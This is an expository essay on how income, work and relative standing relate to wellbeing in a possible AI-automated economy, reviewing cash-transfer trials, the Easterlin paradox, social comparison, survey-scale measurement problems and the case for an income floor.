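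Neither comparison isolates the value of work. People who lose their jobs also lose pay, often for years, and they may have to move house or fear for their future. To separate the effect of work from the effect of money, researchers need to pay people the same amount with and without work.

In 2022, Hussam and colleagues compared a paid job with the same payment without a job among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had few chances to work. Orkin and Ridley report that the job improved the refugees' mental health four times as much as the payment alone. If the payment helped both groups equally, money accounted for a quarter of the job's benefit and the work itself for three-quarters.

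That is the most direct evidence against the idea that cash payments can replace a job. It is compatible with Killingsworth's finding that people are happier when they aren't working, because Killingsworth compared moments in the lives of people who all had jobs. A job could be dull during the workday and still give someone a reason to get up, people to talk to and something to be proud of afterwards.

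The fourfold ratio should not be applied to a rich society without work. It depends on the size of the payment. If the refugees had received ten times as much, the money would presumably have helped them more, while the work would have helped about as much as it did. The ratio also depends on the alternatives to a job. People in a refugee camp have little else to do, whereas people with ample income and freedom of movement could study, travel, raise children or run a football club. A job may also give people special status where few others have one. If nobody needed to work, being without a job might be less shameful than it is now.

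Retired people can live without a job and not suffer as the unemployed do. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Retirees have an income they expect to last, and others think they have earned their rest. People who find more meaning in their jobs may not fare as well without them, and Stevenson notes that meaning at work tends to rise with skill. The end of work could therefore harm surgeons more than cleaners and warehouse workers, even if everyone kept the same income.

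The cash trials cannot fill this gap, because none of those described here gave people enough to stop working for good, let alone did so for a whole society at once. Orkin and Ridley cite a reanalysis of seven programmes in six countries, covering 46,000 adults, in which transfers changed neither employment rates nor hours of work. But those transfers were worth between 4% and 20% of household spending, too little to live on. In the OpenResearch trial, people worked moderately less, and Vivalt and colleagues did not find that other productive activities made up for the lost work.

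### Income and a sense of meaning

Money also seems to do less for meaning than for life satisfaction, which is a further reason for caution. Religion seems to account for the greater sense of purpose in poor countries. On related questions, Stevenson finds that a country's average income had little to do with whether people had felt proud of something, done something interesting or been bored the day before.

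Marinescu goes further and says that higher incomes appear to undermine meaning, while warning that correlation does not show causation. The role of religion makes a causal effect of income doubtful. If people in poor countries find more meaning in life because they are more religious, a transfer would reduce meaning only if it made them less religious or crowded out something else that gives life purpose.

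Within countries, people with higher incomes tend to report more meaning in their lives. Killingsworth reports in an interview with Nautilus that Americans who earn more say their lives are more meaningful. Since 2024, the Japanese government has asked people to rate their sense of *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes give somewhat higher ratings, but Stevenson reports that income matters much less for *ikigai* than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more. These findings also compare different people, so they cannot show whether volunteering gives people a purpose or people with a purpose volunteer.

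They also leave open how much of the meaning that high earners report comes from their work. Marinescu uses two ideas from the philosopher John Danaher to explain what people might lose along with their work. When machines do the work, people's efforts have less effect on the world, which weakens their sense of achievement. People also have fewer chances to contribute something of value to others, and even a generous transfer solves neither problem.

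Stevenson's nearest historical parallel is the American housewife of the mid-20th century. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the need for hard domestic work, but standards of cleanliness rose, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that this work no longer had a compelling purpose. In Killingsworth's terms, married housewives ought to have found it pleasant to live on an income that someone else earned. Yet many went out to work, and the share of women who were in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

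The parallel has limits. Housewives wanted independence as well as purpose, and a husband's salary did not give them independence, whereas a payment that belongs to each person by right would. But housewives could find paid jobs once they wanted something else to do, and people in an economy without work could not.

Marinescu doubts that AI will automate most jobs in the medium term, because physical work that must be done in person remains expensive to automate. If AI does automate most jobs, Marinescu expects lost income to be easier to replace than lost meaning, especially if AI makes the economy much more productive. Wages now push people into activities that are useful to others, and without wages people might need some other encouragement to take up what matters to them. Marinescu does not say what that encouragement would be. The Japanese figures suggest only that clubs, volunteering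 and local community life are worth examining, and more money does not provide these by itself.

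## Relative income, and whether whole countries become happier as they grow

Cash trials and most surveys show what happens when some people have more money than others, but AI could make nearly everyone richer at once. The main evidence on how that would affect wellbeing comes from countries whose economies have grown for decades, and economists have argued for fifty years about how to interpret it.

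### The Easterlin paradox

At any one time, richer people rate their lives more highly than poorer people, and richer countries have higher average ratings than poorer ones. Yet over the long run, countries with faster economic growth do not seem to gain more wellbeing than those with slower growth. The economist Richard Easterlin published the first evidence of this contradiction in 1974, using data over time from the United States alone. Moses Abramovitz, also an economist, named it the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to *Richard A. Easterlin* (O'Connor, 2026). Easterlin used "happiness" to mean evaluative wellbeing.

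The paradox is only that, over the long run, wellbeing does not rise more in countries that grow faster. A country's wellbeing can still rise for decades without contradicting this. It can also fall in a recession and recover afterwards, as it usually does.

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, tested whether wellbeing rose faster in countries where income per head grew faster. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart had 54 suitable countries, with an average of 28 years of data. Across these countries, an extra percentage point of economic growth a year went with an extra 0.001 of a point of life satisfaction a year. In the Gallup World Poll, with 96 countries and 14 years of data, the figure was 0.002. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. At those rates, the extra growth would take 1,000 or 500 years to raise wellbeing by one point.

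On a logarithmic curve with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, an extra percentage point of growth adds only 0.006 of a point a year, so a one-point gain would take about 170 years. The margin of error in the World Values Survey data runs from about −0.003 to 0.005, which narrowly excludes 0.006. In the Gallup data it runs from about −0.004 to 0.008, which is compatible with both no effect and the full effect expected from the curve.

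*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) points out that even by the largest estimate, wellbeing would take about 100 years to rise by one point. But that is faster than the curve predicts, so it isn't evidence that growth raises wellbeing less than the curve suggests.

### The same slope in three comparisons

Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers reach the opposite conclusion in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (2010). They measure how many standard deviations life satisfaction rises with each unit of log income. A slope of 0.35, for example, means that doubling income adds about 0.24 standard deviations.

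The estimated slope is 0.3 to 0.5 between people in the same country and 0.3 to 0.4 between countries. Within countries over time, it is 0.51 in the World Values Survey and 0.17 in the Eurobarometer, a long-running survey of European Union members. The estimates over time are imprecise, but both are clearly above zero and compatible with 0.3 to 0.4. If the slope is the same in all three comparisons, growth raises wellbeing about as much as the differences between rich and poor people suggest.

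Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, also looked for a satiation point between countries. Across 155 countries in the Gallup World Poll, the slope of wellbeing against log income per head was 0.25 where income was below $15,000 and 0.67 where it was higher. The slope was therefore steeper among richer countries, whereas satiation would have flattened it. Even so, an extra dollar per head is associated with only about a third as much additional wellbeing in a country at $40,000 as in one at $5,000. These are national averages, so they cannot show whether a rich person's wellbeing levels off.

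They also compare countries at a single point in time, so something other than income may explain why the rich ones are happier. Easterlin suggested that the first countries to industrialise were also the first to build strong institutions and welfare states. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per head was below $4,000 in 2011 prices. If policies like that raised wellbeing, a country could adopt them before becoming rich, and growth alone might not bring the same benefits.

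### Which countries and which years

Much of the disagreement is over countries that were leaving communism. Their economies collapsed around 1990, and wellbeing probably fell too, but in 13 of them, including Slovenia, the surveys began too late to capture most of the fall, so the data show income and wellbeing recovering together. Including these 13 countries raises Easterlin and O'Connor's estimate from 0.001 to 0.005. In the Gallup data, including all the transition countries raises their estimate from 0.002 to 0.006, which is what the logarithmic curve predicts.

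Easterlin and O'Connor leave these countries out of their main test because a recovery is not a long-run trend, which is a fair reason. They add that among the 13, those that grew faster did not gain wellbeing faster. But leaving out the recovering countries removes many of those where income changed most, and a test with less variation in income is more likely to miss a real effect.

The length of the data also matters, because over ten years a boom can look like a trend. The long-run comparison by Sacks and colleagues covers an average of 11 years, and Easterlin and O'Connor object that Sacks and colleagues could have extended it with the fifth round of the World Values Survey, which was already available. In the Gallup data, lowering the minimum from 12 years of data to 10 raises the estimate from 0.002 to 0.005, even without the transition countries.

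Sacks and colleagues found a positive slope both among the transition countries and among the others, which answers the first objection but not the one about length. Their result also depends heavily on four countries. Without Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea, the long-run slope falls from 0.47 to 0.26, and its margin of error extends down to about zero.

Researchers still disagree about whether countries become happier as they grow, even with longer data. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, used 118 series from 48 countries, each at least 20 years long, and found a considerable correlation between changes in income per head and changes in happiness. O'Connor criticizes earlier work of this kind, arguing that correlating income and happiness within one country at a time mostly picks up booms and slumps. Researchers also disagree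 about what happened in individual countries, such as Japan. Easterlin and O'Connor describe happiness there as flat between 1958 and 1987, despite extraordinary growth, but Sacks and colleagues say it rose about as much as expected after allowing for changes in the survey questions.

The World Values Survey averages for each group of countries are more informative than the single slope. The last column of the table shows what a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.6 would predict from each group's growth.

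| Countries | Growth in income per head, yearly | Actual change in life satisfaction per decade (1–10 scale) | Predicted change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed (23) | 2.3% | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Less developed (21) | 4.2% | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Transition, with data from the collapse (10) | 2.9% | +0.36 | +0.17 |
| Transition, recovery only (13) | 5.1% | +0.92 | +0.30 |

Life satisfaction in less developed countries rose almost exactly as much as the curve predicts, although Pakistan alone accounts for about a third of the average rise. Within that group, a country's growth did not predict its change in life satisfaction well. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its life satisfaction fell. In the transition countries, life satisfaction rose far more than growth can explain, so something else about leaving communism, or recovering from its collapse,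 must have helped.

Developed countries should have gained about 0.4 of a point over three decades but gained less than 0.1. This is the most worrying result for anyone who expects AI-driven growth to make rich countries happier. Income may still have helped while other changes cancelled the benefit. Stevenson points to two such changes in the United States. Loneliness grew, with average time spent with friends falling from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and income gains went mostly to the top. O'Connor cites research in which growth was more likely to accompany rising life satisfaction when inequality was stable or falling and people's trust in one another did not decline.

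### Feelings in Europe, and satisfaction without much money

Studies of whole countries have mostly measured life satisfaction. Those that asked yes-or-no questions about feelings, like the questions behind the $75,000 plateau, found little or no relationship with national income.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) used a finer measure in *Economic development and emotional well-being*. In 2006, 2012, 2014 and 2023, the European Social Survey asked people how much of the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad and felt depressed, with four possible answers to each question. The study combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 10, for about 178,000 people in 33 countries.

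Countries with twice the income per head scored about 0.6 of a point higher. A country also scored higher when its income was above its own average for the period, by a similar amount for the same percentage difference. The slopes for life satisfaction were about 40% to 50% steeper. So higher national income goes with better feelings as well as better judgements of life, at least in Europe.

The gains are surprisingly large. In Killingsworth's American data, doubling a household's income is associated with a rise of only about 0.1 points on the same range. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that national income reflects much more than what people can buy for themselves, including things like hospitals, safe streets and trust between strangers. When Fors Connolly and colleagues accounted for social trust, the difference in wellbeing between rich and poor countries shrank.

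Four surveys in 17 years are too few to distinguish a lasting gain from the effects of the 2008 crash and recovery, so the study does not refute the paradox. The pattern also varied by country. In several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, wellbeing was the same or lower when national income was higher.

People can also be satisfied with very little money. In 2024, Eric Galbraith and colleagues published a survey of 2,966 people in Indigenous and other local communities at 19 sites around the world, where most people had money incomes of less than $1,000 a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8, as high as in the happiest rich countries.

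Many people in these communities grow, catch or gather much of what they need, so a low money income does not mean they go without. They may also use the scale differently from people in rich countries. The survey shows that people can report high life satisfaction without a high income, but more money might still make them more satisfied.

### Adaptation and comparison

Economists usually explain the paradox by two mechanisms. People get used to an income, so a raise gradually loses its effect (adaptation), and they judge their income against other people's (comparison).

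Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, use a simple formula for adaptation in a computer simulation. Each person has an income they are used to, and wellbeing depends on how far their actual income is above or below it. In each period, the accustomed income moves some of the way towards the actual one:

new accustomed income = *α* × last income + (1 − *α*) × last accustomed income

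The adaptation rate, *α*, is between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and someone used to €100 a month starts to receive €120. At first they are €20 ahead of what they are used to, then €10, then €5, and eventually the raise makes no difference. If they got another €20 raise every period, the gap would level off at €40. Growth would then keep them happier than they would be without it, but they would not keep getting happier, and they would feel worse if it stopped.

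Rich countries are happier than poor ones, which would not be the case if people adapted completely to their incomes. Sacks and colleagues note that national incomes in 1980 and 2006 had a correlation of 0.93, so people had decades to get used to the differences.

Comparison can explain both halves of the paradox. Suppose that

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *Y* − *c* ln *R*

where *Y* is a person's own income and *R*, the reference income, is the average income of the people they compare themselves with. The weight *b* is how much their own income matters, and *c* is how much the reference income matters. If only one person's income doubles, their wellbeing rises by *b* ln 2. If everyone's income doubles, *Y* and *R* both double, and each person's wellbeing rises by

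(*b* − *c*) ln 2

If *c* equals *b*, the two effects cancel and growth shared by everyone adds nothing to happiness. Richer people in a survey would still report being happier than poorer ones, with the full slope *b*, because people who share a reference group have the same *R*.

This is a problem for most of the evidence on income and wellbeing. Economics Observatory reports that, within more than 150 countries, people with twice the household income rate their wellbeing about 0.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. If *c* were half of *b*, doubling everyone's income would add only 0.15 points.

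Sacks and colleagues estimate *c* by comparing slopes. If people compare themselves with others in their own country, the slope between people is *b* and the slope between countries is *b* − *c*. They find that the two slopes are about equal and conclude that comparison matters little, if at all.

Their ranges allow comparison to have a larger effect than that. If the slope between people were 0.5 and the slope between countries 0.3, *c* would be 0.2, or two-fifths of *b*. The slope between people is also uncertain. It was only 0.22 to 0.28 before they adjusted for temporary ups and downs in income, and that adjustment applied American estimates to the whole world. If good institutions explain part of the wellbeing gap between rich and poor countries, the slope between countries overstates the effect of income, and *c* is underestimated. Still, if *c* equalled *b* and people compared themselves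 only with their compatriots, income would give rich countries no advantage, and institutions would have to explain the whole gap.

### Neighbours, tax records and rank

More direct tests look at what happens when other people's incomes differ or become easier to see. Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) matched Americans' survey answers with average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income, which would make *c* about equal to *b*. The effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison were the cause.

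Luttmer followed the same people over time, which helps to rule out the explanation that unhappy people move to rich areas. But neighbours were not randomly assigned, and a result about local areas may not hold for a whole country. Luttmer's result is hard to reconcile with the small role for comparison that Sacks and colleagues find.

Norway provides a cleaner test, because information changed while incomes did not. Tax records there had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could easily look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. If the happiness gap was 100 before the change, it was 129 afterwards, so the new information accounts for 29 of the 129, or more than a fifth. Comparison probably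 accounts for more than that, since Norwegians had some idea of one another's incomes before 2001. The wider gap does not show what happened to average happiness, because richer people may have felt better, poorer people may have felt worse, or both.

People may care more about their income rank than about the average income around them. If so, extra income should raise life satisfaction more in more equal countries, because it moves people up more ranks. Among five people with incomes of $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $40,000, an extra $11,000 takes the middle person to the top. If the incomes are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $120,000, the same $11,000 leaves that person in third place. *Inequality and Social Rank* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction.

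In World Values Survey data from 42 countries, a 10% rise in income was associated with a gain in life satisfaction 2.5 times as large in a very equal country as in a very unequal one. Gallup data from 76 countries showed the same pattern overall, though more weakly. Among the richest quarter of countries, the size of the gain had no clear relationship with the Gini index, the usual measure of inequality, but it did with an alternative measure. Equal and unequal countries also differ in other ways, so these results suggest but don't prove that income rank affects life satisfaction.

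The evidence suggests that people benefit from a higher income partly because of what it buys and partly because it puts them ahead of others, though the size of the second effect is still very uncertain. If only rank mattered, rich and poor countries would be equally satisfied on average, and they are not. If, in addition, each step up the ranking were worth the same, no economic policy could raise average wellbeing, because the average rank stays the same however rich or equal a country becomes.

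### Goods that abundance cannot multiply

Other people's incomes can matter even to someone who envies no one. Positional goods, such as a house with the best view in town or a ticket to the most sought-after concert, are valuable because few people can have them. In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch argued that people want more of these goods as they get richer. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* summarises the consequences: people spend more time competing for positional goods, prices rise, and the goods take up a growing share of the economy.

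Suppose a town has 100 houses by the sea and 1,000 families who want one. The houses go to the 100 families who can pay most. If every family's income rises tenfold, the same 100 families will probably get the same houses, at about ten times the price. A family without a seaside house could have bought one if only its own income had risen tenfold. In the formula, this competition works just like comparison, with *b* including the advantage of outbidding others and *c* removing that advantage when everyone's income grows.

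AI could make food, medicine and entertainment far cheaper, but it would not create any more seafront. The Economist expects land to stay scarce even if AI does all valuable work at almost no cost, and thinks housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries. More building could relieve the part of that scarcity that comes from a shortage of homes, but it cannot give everyone the best view.

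But competition for status doesn't have to be about money. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and video-game contests have become an industry even though computers can beat the human players. Each contest has only one winner, but people can keep inventing new contests, and many enjoy playing even when they lose.

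## Whether survey answers can be compared and added up

Life satisfaction has no natural unit, as *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) points out. Yet most studies of income and wellbeing treat the steps between survey answers as equal and as meaning the same for everyone. Unequal steps can give the wrong shape for the income curve, and if people's numbers mean different things, researchers can't add one person's gain to another's loss. Researchers often assume that neither problem is serious, as *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) does openly.

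### The reporting function

People answering a wellbeing survey turn a feeling into a number by an unknown rule, called the reporting function. A chart of their answers against income therefore combines two curves, one for how income affects wellbeing and one for how people report wellbeing. A bend in the chart could come from either curve.

Suppose a perfect instrument could measure true wellbeing in its own units. The table shows average wellbeing and average survey answers in two imaginary countries.

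| Household income | Country A: wellbeing | Country A: answer | Country B: wellbeing | Country B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 40 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 7 | 50 | 7 |
| $100,000 | 60 | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| $200,000 | 70 | 8.1 | 62 | 9 |
| $400,000 | 80 | 8.2 | 64 | 10 |

In a hypothetical country A, every doubling of income adds 10 units of wellbeing, but people hesitate to give an answer above 8, so their answers level off at $100,000 even though wellbeing keeps rising. In country B, wellbeing almost stops rising at $100,000, but the answers keep climbing because people raise their answer by a whole point for every 2 units of wellbeing above 60. A complete plateau would show up in the answers unless richer people used higher numbers for the same feeling, since people who feel the same should otherwise give the same answer.

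Kaiser and Oswald give two reasons why the reporting function might be curved. People may treat the scale like school marks, which in many countries almost never reach the maximum. Or people may be capable of more suffering than happiness, in which case the lowest answers cover a wider range of feelings than the highest.

Either could affect the $10,000 gift study, in which poorer recipients reported larger gains. If a gift raises a poor person's answer from 4 to 6 and a richer person's from 8 to 8.5, the richer person may have gained less, or may have gained just as much but avoided saying 9. Kaiser and Oswald believe the study's conclusion is correct, but they call the reporting function a "fundamental, little recognized, and so far unsolved" problem for claims that redistribution raises happiness.

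### Reversing a result by relabelling the scale

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that surveys cannot even establish which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument depends on relabelling, which means giving the answers new numbers in the same order but with different gaps between them.

Suppose everyone in one town answers 5, while in a second town half the people answer 2 and half answer 9. If every step on the scale represents the same change in happiness, the second town is happier, with an average of 5.5. But if each step below 5 counts twice as much as each step above it, the people who answer 2 are 6 units below the first town and those who answer 9 are 4 units above it, so the second town is less happy on average.

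A reversal like this is possible whenever one group's happiness is more spread out than the other's. Economists often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. If the two groups have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, Bond and Lang can stretch one end of the scale exponentially until the averages are equal. The stretch they need is

*c* = 2(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²)

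A positive *c* stretches the top of the scale, a negative *c* stretches the bottom, and any more extreme value reverses the ranking. A stretch that reverses the ranking always exists unless the two spreads are exactly equal.

In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) reverse nine well-known findings in this way, including the Easterlin paradox in the United States. If happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, Americans' average happiness fell slightly as national income rose between 1973 and 2006, and the spread of happiness narrowed. The fall disappears at a *c* of −0.68. At that value, a stretch of the scale as wide as "pretty happy" counts for about half as much as an equally wide stretch just below it. To turn the fall into a statistically significant rise, the upper stretch would have to count for only about a tenth as much. The milder relabelling amounts to saying that escaping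 misery matters more than becoming very happy, which is not an absurd view.

Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups share a reporting function, a test that requires a question with at least four possible answers. They rejected a shared function every time, which is a reason for caution when comparing groups. But the test still assumes a bell curve or a stretched version of one, and in large surveys it can detect differences too small to matter.

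The main reply is that a relabelling can be possible without being believable. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) give a simple test of whether any relabelling could reverse a result. For income, a researcher checks whether richer people are less likely to answer 0, less likely to answer 1 or below, and so on up the scale. If they are in every case, richer people have the higher average however far apart the answers are spaced. Kaiser and Vendrik regard Bond and Lang's kind of reversal as speculative in such cases, because it depends on how feelings vary among people who give the same answer.

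*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) applies the test to 1.2 million Americans' answers to Gallup's 0-to-10 question about their lives. After adjusting for age, education, employment and other factors, it finds that no relabelling could reverse the positive association with income. The direction of the income effect is therefore much less doubtful than Bond and Lang's general result suggests, at least for evaluative wellbeing.

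### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur also measured how unevenly people use the scale. They asked 1,127 Americans and Britons to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to use sliders to place the numbers along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant. The sliders started at random positions to avoid influencing the answers.

The researchers summarised each person's gaps in an index that is 0 if all steps are equally wide and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, and very few people scored above 0.5. Around 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal.

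Describing one's own use of a scale is an odd task, so the researchers tried other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which showed how many centimetres each step covered. This method gave an index of about 0.14. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite research in which people's likelihood of leaving their jobs and homes fell in a nearly straight line as their satisfaction with them rose, as one would expect if the steps were about equal.

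To see how much this unevenness matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates. A relabelling no more uneven than people's typical use of the scale could reverse about 25% of them, but almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results.

The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. If the steps between survey answers are equal, the Gallup data imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are plausibly unequal, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. This matters for the income curve because its curvature also depends on relative effects, in this case how much a dollar adds to wellbeing at one income compared with another.

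### Using the speed of an answer

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times to look for information that survey answers leave out. If people answer faster the further they are from the borderline between two answers, someone who feels wonderful will say "happy" sooner than someone who is barely content. Response times can then reveal differences in how strongly people feel, even when they give the same answer.

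Liu and Netzer checked this in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Participants first chose between broad answers, such as "rather happy" and "rather unhappy", and then gave a more precise one. Those who later said "very happy" had answered the first question faster, on average, than those who later said "moderately happy". The same pattern appeared in all 28 such comparisons, covering happiness, trust, politics and other subjects, and 25 were statistically significant at the 1% level. To allow for people who are generally quick or slow, the researchers compared each response time with how long the person took to state their marital status.

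In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) used 3,743 of these responses to test whether the happiness gained from an extra dollar falls as income rises. The survey had three income groups: below $40,000, $40,000 to $70,000, and above $70,000. If their typical incomes are $20,000, $55,000 and $90,000, an equal mix of the poorest and richest groups has the same average income as the middle group. If each extra dollar adds less happiness than the one before, the middle group should be happier on average than the mix.

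Counting "happy" answers cannot settle this, because the rich people who say they are happy might be ecstatic. But ecstatic people would answer very quickly. Benkert and colleagues therefore set a time limit, counted the happy answers given within it and subtracted the unhappy ones. If the middle group has the higher net count at every time limit, its average happiness must be higher, whatever the exact relationship between response speed and happiness.

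The middle group fell slightly short at some of the shortest time limits, but chance could explain the gap. The p-values were between 0.93 and 0.96 for every mix of rich and poor the researchers tried, so the data give no reason to reject falling marginal happiness. The data do reject the opposite pattern, in which each extra dollar adds more happiness than the last (p < 0.001).

This evidence is useful because it doesn't require equal steps on a scale, though it does require speed and feeling to be related in the same way for rich and poor people, and for happy and unhappy answers. The test is stricter than a comparison of averages, so the opposite pattern could fail it and still be true, although that seems unlikely given how badly it failed. With only three income groups and no adjustment for health, age or anything else, the test can't show the exact shape of the curve or whether money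 caused the differences. It also can't show what happens at $200,000, because everyone above $70,000 is in one group.

The method is hard to apply to existing surveys. Someone who hesitates before answering 6 out of 10 may be close to 5 or close to 7, and the delay does not show which. Liu and Netzer suggest using questions with only two answers and recording how long people take to respond.

### Whether a 10 still means what it used to

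Answers are also hard to compare over time because people may redefine a 10 as life improves, which researchers call rescaling. Someone in 1990 might have imagined the best possible life with that year's medicine, travel and entertainment, while someone today imagines a better one. Both might answer 7, even though the second person feels better.

Rescaling is easy to confuse with adaptation because both keep average answers flat while incomes rise. But with rescaling, people feel better and still report the same number, so surveys understate how much good growth has done.

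The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik looked for rescaling by comparing how happy people said they were in the past with how happy they later remembered being. If someone answered 7 in 2010 but now remembers 2010 as a 6, they may be interpreting the scale differently. Using this method, Prati and Senik estimate that surveys understate Americans' happiness by 80% to 140%. But people may also misremember the past, or like to believe that their lives have improved.

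Another test uses major life events. If each point on the scale now covers more wellbeing, losing a job should lower people's answers by fewer points than it once did. An analysis of about 650,000 answers from a German survey that follows the same people over time found that the average effect of six life events on people's answers shrank by about 40% between 1991 and 2022. If these events still affect wellbeing as much as they did in 1991, each point now covers about 1.7 times as much wellbeing.

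That estimate is probably far too high. If a 0 has kept its meaning, a German who answers 7 today would be at 11.7 on the scale of 1991, a rise of 4.7 points. On the logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.6, doubling someone's income adds only 0.4 of a point, or 0.7 after stretching the curve by the same factor, and real incomes in Germany rose by much less than that over the period. The effects of a partner's death, a separation and a new relationship also stayed fairly stable, although rescaling should have shrunk them too. Unemployment may instead hurt less than it did, for instance because more people have a partner who earns.

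But even slight rescaling could change the conclusions about growth. Over three decades, life satisfaction in developed countries rose about 0.35 points less than the logarithmic curve predicted. If the average answer is around 7, a 5% stretch in the scale would be enough to hide a gain of that size. No method can yet measure rescaling that precisely, so the flat averages are weak evidence that growth has stopped helping people in rich countries.

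### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

Some people seem to simplify the scale. *A critique of the econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2017) found that Canadians' answers cluster at 8, as expected, but also at 0, 5 and 10. The extra clusters are largest among people who did not finish high school and shrink as education rises. Barrington-Leigh suggests that people who are less comfortable with numbers treat the question as a choice between bad, middling and good.

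This can distort the estimated effect of income, because people with less education also tend to earn less. If a poorer person with a satisfaction of 8 rounds it up to 10 while a richer person with the same satisfaction reports 8, the poorer person appears more satisfied. Rounding down to 5 has the opposite effect, so the overall bias depends on how many people round each way. After modelling this behaviour, Barrington-Leigh concludes that standard methods significantly underestimate the effects of both income and education on life satisfaction. Rounding could also explain why, in earlier research, people who rated their lives 10 had lower incomes and less education than those who chose 9.

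Kaiser and Lepinteur found less sign of rounding. After people had picked a whole number, the researchers asked what exact value they would have given if any were allowed. Most chose a value within half a point of their first answer, including those who had answered 0, 5 or 10. But people may have wanted to seem consistent, so this doesn't rule out rounding. If rounding up is most common among poor people, the measured curve is too flat at low incomes, and surveys understate how much an income floor would help.

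### How far the income curve could move

Unequal steps between survey answers cannot plausibly overturn the finding that an extra dollar raises wellbeing more for poorer people. If an extra dollar were in fact worth the same to everyone, answers would follow the logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.6 only if each step on the 0-to-10 scale were about five times as large as the step below it. A scale that uneven would score 0.8 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, where the average is 0.17 and scores above 0.5 are rare.

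For an extra dollar to do as much good at $200,000 as at $20,000, a one-point rise on the survey scale would also have to mean ten times as much to the richer person. The slider task could not test this directly, because it measured the spacing of points on each person's scale but did not compare the lengths of different people's scales.

The exact curvature is much less certain. Suppose all of the typical unevenness took the form of steps that steadily widen or narrow towards the top of the scale, and that people on $20,000 give an average answer of 6.5. With equal steps, an extra dollar adds 10% as much wellbeing for someone on $200,000 as for someone on $20,000. That figure rises to 12% with widening steps and falls to about 7% with narrowing ones, so the curvature could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.2 instead of exactly 1. This range is close to a worst case for steady changes in step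 size, because people's scales differ and some of the unevenness would cancel out. But it includes values on both sides of 1, so unequal steps alone could decide whether the curve seems to have a ceiling.

Small bends in the line relating happiness to income are even less certain. If all of the typical unevenness in the scale were in one step, that step would be about three times as wide as each of the others, enough to put a visible bend in a straight line. The faster rise in happiness above $100,000 among the happiest Americans could therefore come from the way people use the top of the scale. A flat line at a fixed percentile is harder to attribute to uneven steps. If the 15th-percentile score is the same at $100,000 and $200,000, it stays the same under any relabelling of the scale that applies to everyone. It could still be misleading if richer people have to feel happier to give the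 same score.

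## A floor for everyone

Of the three uses of AI-generated wealth, a floor depends least on who is right about how wellbeing changes with income. The argument for it starts from the claim that an extra dollar adds more wellbeing the poorer the recipient. If so, a government with a fixed sum to give away should raise the poorest person's income to match the second poorest's, then raise both to match the third's, and so on until the money runs out.

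Suppose four people have incomes of $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000, and the government has $4,000 to spend. The first $1,000 brings the poorest person up to $2,000, and the other $3,000 brings the poorest two up to $3,500 each. Nobody now has less than $3,500, so the result is a floor, and its height depends on the budget.

The argument needs three more premises before it supports a policy:

- Money has to cause the gain. Cash trials in poor countries support this well, while those in the United States support it much less.
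- Paying for the floor must not destroy more wellbeing than the floor creates. The tax itself is a small problem, because it can fall on people whose dollars do less for them. Incentives are a bigger one. If a government tops up every income to $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 gains nothing by earning another $1,000.
- A gain in wellbeing for a poor person has to count at least as much as an equal gain for a richer one. Simple addition satisfies this, and so does any rule that gives extra weight to the worst off.

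### What $1 million buys

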